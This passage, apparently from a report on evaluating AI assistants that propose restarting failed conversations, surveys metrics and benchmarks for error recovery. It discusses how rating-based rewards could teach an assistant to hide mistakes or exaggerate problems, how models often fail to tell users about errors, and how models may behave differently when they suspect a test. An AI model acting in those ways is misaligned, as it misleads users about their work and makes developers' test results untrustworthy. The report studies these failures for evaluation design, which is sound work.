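Many users dislike hearing that an hour's work rests on a mistake. If the reward came from their ratings, the assistant could learn to say nothing, or to propose a restart only when the user already seemed annoyed. If it came from how often they accept, the assistant could learn to exaggerate the problem or to promise that nothing will be lost. The restart reward avoids both by measuring whether the task succeeds. But users' displeasure could still affect it through c, the amount subtracted for the user's time and lost work. If the developer raised c to 0.40 for users who react badly, the proposal in the first row would earn 0.60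 − 0.40 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the assistant would learn to keep quiet with those users. The value of c should therefore not depend on how welcome the news is. A separate check could compare the proposal's claims, such as that the assistant never opened the data file, with the record.

All these safeguards require a way to tell whether the task succeeded. A test suite can check this for the date example, but no program can check it for a conversation like Allan Brooks's, where the user and the assistant had come to share a false belief and the user might have called the result a success. RLSTA's anchor reward works without a checker, but it favours the answer the model would give to a clean statement of the request, and in such a case the request would contain the mistake.

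## How can the behaviour be tested?

A test of an assistant that proposes restarts has to measure how many tasks users finish, how many restarts were needless, and how much time and information users lose. Task completion alone is not enough because an assistant could raise it by restarting nearly every conversation, including those that were going well.

### What to measure

The measures below apply to a set of saved conversations. In the failing ones, restarting would improve the chance of success enough to justify the inconvenience to the user. In the others, continuing would work at least as well as restarting.

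| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Failures caught | The share of failing conversations in which the assistant proposes a restart |
| Delay | The turn of the proposal minus the turn of the first error |
| False restarts | The share of the other conversations in which the assistant proposes a restart |
| Further interactions to success | All later messages and tool calls, including those in runs that fail, divided by the number of successes |
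| Valid information lost | The share of correct facts, constraints and results that the new conversation lacks |
| User effort | What the user has to read, check, decide and repeat |

An average delay can be misleading because it leaves out the failures a model never catches. Suppose one model catches ten failures, each after two turns. Another catches the same ten just as quickly, plus twenty harder ones after eight turns. The second model is better, but its average delay is six turns instead of two. The share of all failures caught within two, five and ten turns is a more informative measure. The shortest delay isn't always best, since Duan and colleagues found that agents fixed about half of their recorded errors without any help.

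The count of interactions has to include failed runs for a similar reason. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how agents recover from errors when they have a written repair plan. On errors with a known fix, the median run took between 7 and 12 calls to the model. But dividing all the calls by the number of complete recoveries gives 21 calls per recovery for GPT-6.1-sol and 415 for Llama 3.3 70B, because most of Llama's runs failed.

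In an invented example, a test reports only task success, and 40 of its 100 conversations have gone wrong. The assistant would complete the task in 25% of those if it carried on and in 75% if it restarted. In the 60 healthy conversations, it would complete the task 90% of the time either way.

| Assistant | Tasks solved | Failures caught | False restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restarts | 64 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 |
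| Restarts selectively | 82 | 36 of 40 | 3 of 60 |
| Always restarts | 84 | 40 of 40 | 60 of 60 |

The assistant that always restarts solves the most tasks, but it also makes 60 users check a summary and leave conversations that were going well.

### Noticing a change of subject

Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Continuity* whether ten models notice a user's change of subject and then drop the old material. They joined the opening of one conversation to the opening of another, so they knew exactly where the subject changed. Some conversations were factual questions and answers, and others were social chats.

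After each user message except the first, the model answered, labelled the message as a change of subject or a continuation, and listed the relevant earlier messages. At a change of subject, the correct list is empty. The over-carry rate is the share of subject changes where the model lists at least one earlier message.

The researchers scored the labels with F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of real changes it catches:

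F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Model | Questions: F1 for changes | Questions: over-carry | Chats: F1 for changes | Chats: over-carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 10.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 44.6% | 0.81 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88.2% | 0.55 | 94.5% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 24.8% |

GPT-4o mini had the best F1 of all ten models on the chats, yet it listed old messages at every change of subject. A model can evidently detect a change without dropping what came before it. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation. An opening phrase such as "switching gears" helped, raising o3's F1 on the chats from 0.76 to 0.86.

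These models are now old, and the test doesn't measure how much valid information a model loses, because Sinha and colleagues considered it too hard to decide which earlier messages a continuation needs. A model that always returned an empty list would therefore get a perfect over-carry rate. More importantly for restarts, a change of subject isn't the same as a conversation going wrong. The subject never changes in the date example, so a model could get a perfect score on this test and still write a fourth time-zone patch.

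### Starting an agent from a broken state

Other tests begin after something has gone wrong. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, describes a simple one. GPT-4o mini first attempts a set of command-line tasks. When it fails, another agent takes over with the files GPT-4o mini left behind. The models Letta tested averaged 26.3% on the tasks from a clean start and 11.2% when they took over.

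Some of this drop may occur because the tasks GPT-4o mini fails are harder than average, but that wouldn't easily explain why the ranking changed. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best model from a clean start, with 34.8%, but came third at recovery, where GPT-5 was best despite scoring 20.2% from a clean start.

The new agents did best with the files alone, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full record. KC and Budathoki found the opposite, but they interrupted the first agent whether or not it had gone wrong. A test of handoff summaries should therefore use conversations that have failed.

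Letta's scores don't show whether an agent noticed the problem. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores noticing and recovery separately for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its test, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error. Experts found the step that caused each failure and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. An agent then took over zero, one, three or five steps after the error.

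Success rates fell when the models took over later. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of tasks when it took over immediately and 33.5% when it took over after five steps. For a system combining GPT-5.1 with a smaller model, the rate fell from 55.8% to 29.1%. Qwen3-VL-Plus recognised the error immediately in 65.4% of cases and the GPT-5.1 system in only 34.6%, a difference that measuring only final success would mostly have hidden.

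Bad framings tend to last longer than five steps. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents take over tasks at points up to 25 steps after an error. Most of the tasks involved several applications. They built 2,250 starting points from 619 natural failures by six models. Without a hint, the models noticed the error in 19.8 to 37.7% of cases, after an average of 9 to 42 steps. When the error was 25 steps old, no model recovered from any of its failures. By then the screenshot of the error had left the context, which held only the latest 20 screenshots.

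The researchers ran each case with no hint, with only a warning that an error had occurred, and with the error's location and type. The warning alone improved agents' results only about a third as much as the full hint did. Dokme and colleagues also varied the help, but telling agents where the error was hardly changed how often they corrected it. Most of the models they tested were fairly small open ones. But the strongest, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 24% of errors on customer-service tasks unaided, 29% with a warning, 37% with the location and 42% with a repair plan. Testers could use hints like these to find out whether an assistant failed to propose a restart because it missed the problem or because it couldn't identify the bad assumption.

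### Did the agent repair the damage and tell the user?

Dokme and colleagues come closest to testing how an assistant should treat a user after a mistake. They built 129 saved states from errors that agents made in customer service, sequences of tool calls, and personal apps. They tested twelve models, and all the models given the same set of tasks resumed from the same states. The researchers scored whether the agent corrected the error, finished the task, and preserved data it shouldn't change. In tasks with a simulated user, they also scored whether the agent told the user about the error.

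Complete recovery was rare. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of its unaided runs and 27% of its runs with a repair plan. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own check left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. Llama 3.3 70B corrected 26% of the customer-service errors when given a plan but never recovered completely.

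Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Models that admitted the error didn't always repair it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of runs but corrected nothing.

GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries took a median of 15 calls when the plan told it to ask permission before making the correction, compared with 11 without a plan, when it usually corrected the error first. A test of restarts should count the extra calls that asking requires, even when asking is the right thing to do.

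### Replaying the last turn

A test can also hold a failed conversation fixed and regenerate only the assistant's last reply. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* used this method to compare AC3 with other ways of editing the context. Every method starts from the same messages, so differences earlier in the conversation can't affect the result. Testing a set of roughly 20 conversations this way costs about four to six cents with GPT-5-mini.

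Replay can show whether a clean context improves the next answer. But the user can't react, so it can't show whether they would accept the restart or whether the benefit would last. It also can't measure how late the assistant would propose a restart, because the evaluator has already chosen the turn.

Selecting conversations that failed also exaggerates the benefit of a restart, because some of them failed through bad luck. To separate luck from the effect of the restart, the evaluator should regenerate the reply from the unchanged conversation as well, or choose conversations regardless of whether they failed.

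Replay can measure lost information directly. The same researchers added one false and one true statement to the assistant's side of 145 conversations. In the 126 that passed a check of the method, AC3's Reset removed the false statement 123 times, but it also removed most of the true ones. A test has to score removal and preservation together, because a program could get a perfect score on either one alone by deleting everything or changing nothing.

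This table compares the tests using the steps involved in proposing a restart. None of them scores the decision between restarting and carrying on.

| Test | Notice | Choose what to keep | Propose | Resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Changes of subject | Dropping old messages only | No | No |
| Letta | No | Compares a summary with the full record | No | Yes |
| Bu and colleagues | Yes, at takeover | No | No | Yes |
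| Hu and colleagues | Yes, with the delay | No | No | Yes |
| Dokme and colleagues | Only through what the agent tells the user | No | Telling the user about an error | Yes |
| Replay with AC3 | No | Yes | No | The next reply only |

### When the restart is the error

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in teams of AI agents into 14 types, in a commonly used system called MAST. One type is conversation reset, which *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines as an "unwarranted restart of the dialogue, losing progress." Conversation resets made up 2.2% of the failures in MAST's data, compared with 15.7% for step repetition, which a restart might have prevented.

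This definition covers only "unwarranted" restarts, so a justified restart isn't a failure. The category also doesn't perfectly fit an assistant and a user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that it assumes agents working in one shared process, whereas a user remembers the conversation even if the assistant's context is empty. But the user still loses progress if the assistant has to repeat its work.

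A single benchmark can penalise both missed and needless restarts by using macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 for restarting and the F1 for carrying on. In the invented example, the assistant that always restarts scores 0.57 for restarting and 0 for carrying on, so it averages 0.29. The one that never restarts averages 0.38, and the selective one averages 0.93. Sinha and colleagues also reported F1 for both changes of subject and continuations. On the factual questions, Mistral 7B scored 0.21 and 0.18, which suggests that it labelled nearly every message a change of subject.

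The two rates should be reported alongside their average, because real conversations may go wrong less often than those in the test. The selective assistant catches 90% of failures and makes false proposals in 5% of healthy conversations. In the test, 36 of its 39 proposals are right. If only 5% of real conversations needed a restart, it would make about 45 correct proposals and 48 false ones in 1,000 conversations. A developer who knows both rates can estimate these numbers before releasing the assistant.

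### A test for restart proposals

A fuller test could include both failed conversations and conversations that only look like failures. The design below uses variations on the date example, and nobody appears to have built such a test yet.

| Conversation | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A natural failure | Three patches share the wrong diagnosis | Propose a restart |
| Slow progress | The bug is in four functions, and three patches have fixed three of them | Carry on |
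| A change of mind | The user asked for universal time and now wants the customer's local time | Update the work |
| An unsolvable task | The test can pass only if a public function changes, which the user has forbidden | Explain the conflict |

The first two conversations should be about the same length and contain the same number of failing tests. Otherwise, a model could do well by proposing a restart after every third failure. Each unsolvable task should also have a nearly identical version that the assistant can solve, so that a model can't do well by always giving up.

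To check the right response for each conversation, the evaluator would run copies of it forward with and without a restart, as in the training reward. This takes many runs. If about half succeed either way, 50 runs of each kind still leave a standard error of

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points, in the difference between the two success rates. Conversations with a smaller difference than about 20 points are too uncertain to label individually. Keeping only the clear cases would make the test easier than real use, so the evaluator could keep the uncertain ones in a separate group and compare only the average results of different assistants.

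The labels also depend on the model. A strong model might recover from a conversation that a weaker one should restart, so the evaluator should repeat the forward runs for each model. *UndoBench* (2026) measures recovery only on tasks the agent can complete when nothing goes wrong, which separates the ability to recover from the ability to do the task. The same rule would suit the natural failures, but it would exclude the unsolvable tasks, so those need their own score.

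An evaluator also needs evidence that a task is unsolvable. Dokme and colleagues called an error impossible to fix only when they could prove from the environment's code that no available action would fix it. They put 15 of their 129 errors in this category, demonstrated a fix for 57, and left the other 57 as unknown. An evaluator who treated the unknown ones as impossible would reward assistants for giving up on problems they might have solved.

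For the natural failures, the evaluator can start every model from the same conversation or start each model from its own failures. Using the same conversation makes the comparison fair, but most of the models inherit another model's mistakes. Hu and colleagues had each agent take over its own failures, which is closer to real use. However, GPT-5.5 had 27 failures and OpenCUA-72B had 166, so the models faced different problems. A test could use both methods and report the results separately.

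### Was the abandoned approach working?

A sensible-sounding proposal to restart does not prove good judgement, because restarting can throw away good work. When Wang, Lyu and colleagues restarted software tasks from scratch, the new runs failed on 27.5% of the tasks that the original runs would have solved.

To check whether a restart was needed, the evaluator would save the files and context when the assistant proposes it. Hidden tests could show whether the current solution already works. If it doesn't, the evaluator could continue several copies of the conversation with the old approach and restart others. Suppose the old approach succeeds in 16 of 20 runs and restarting succeeds in 15. The proposal would be a false restart, even though the restarted copies usually succeeded.

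The evaluator needs new forward runs, because the assistant may have made progress since the runs that produced the original label. A different model should do some of the new runs, in case the assistant works badly on the approach it wanted to abandon. The evaluator should also compare the proposal with the log. If the assistant blames a missing file, for example, the log will show whether it tried to open the file.

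The evaluator could also give identical conversations different stated purposes. If the assistant proposes more restarts for one purpose than for another, something other than the state of the work is influencing its decisions.

### Simulated users and model judges

Most of these tests would need simulated users, because the evaluator has to run each conversation many times. Simulated users can distort the task, and the researchers who checked the conversations for AC3 found that the simulator sometimes changed a requirement or left out a detail. They had GPT-5 look for conversations whose user messages no longer contained enough information, and removed 3 of 23 maths problems and 6 of 25 code problems. They did this once, using the original conversations, and removed the same problems for every method. Checking each method's edited context separately would have removed more of the failures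 that followed a reset, because a reset combines the user's messages into one.

A simulated user also has to decide whether to accept a restart. If it always accepts, the test can't distinguish a clear proposal from a misleading one. To see whether the assistant responds properly, the evaluator could give some simulated users a relevant fact, such as the carrier's change of schedule, and have others refuse. But only tests with real users can show how often people accept good and false proposals, or how much effort a restart takes.

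Model judges can also be unreliable. In *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026), open models labelled failures using MAST. Without extra help, five models or model families achieved an F1 of only 14 to 38%. Judges can also disagree about which reply is better, as they did over AC3's Reset. In another check, however, a judge from a different model family agreed with GPT-5-mini on 87.5% of comparisons.

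A judge should be more reliable when it answers narrow questions with evidence than when it decides which conversation is better. Dokme and colleagues used programs to check the task and the data. They had a judge decide whether an agent had admitted its error, required it to quote the message, and rejected 32 of 1,795 judgements because the quotation didn't match. Two of the researchers separately checked the judge's work on ten customer-service cases and agreed with all 60 of its answers, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. A judge of restart proposals could similarly quote the sentence that explains what the user would lose.

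### Models that suspect a test

If a conversation looks like a test, the model might be more careful than usual, or propose a restart because the failure looks staged. An obviously planted error or a history written in another model's style could give the test away. The instructions can reveal even more. *Beyond Continuity* explicitly asks the model in its instructions whether the subject has changed, so the results don't show whether the model would have considered this without being asked.

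*Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer rarely try to recover unless told to, and describes their ability as "latent rather than absent." A restart test should therefore give the assistant its normal instructions and never mention restarting. Natural failures from the assistant's own conversations would give it fewer clues than planted ones.

Even then, an assistant might suspect a test without writing anything about it. With users' permission, a developer could compare the restarts it proposes in the test with those it proposes in everyday use, and apply the check on abandoned work to a sample of both. If it made few false restarts in the test but many with real users, the developer shouldn't rely on the test score.
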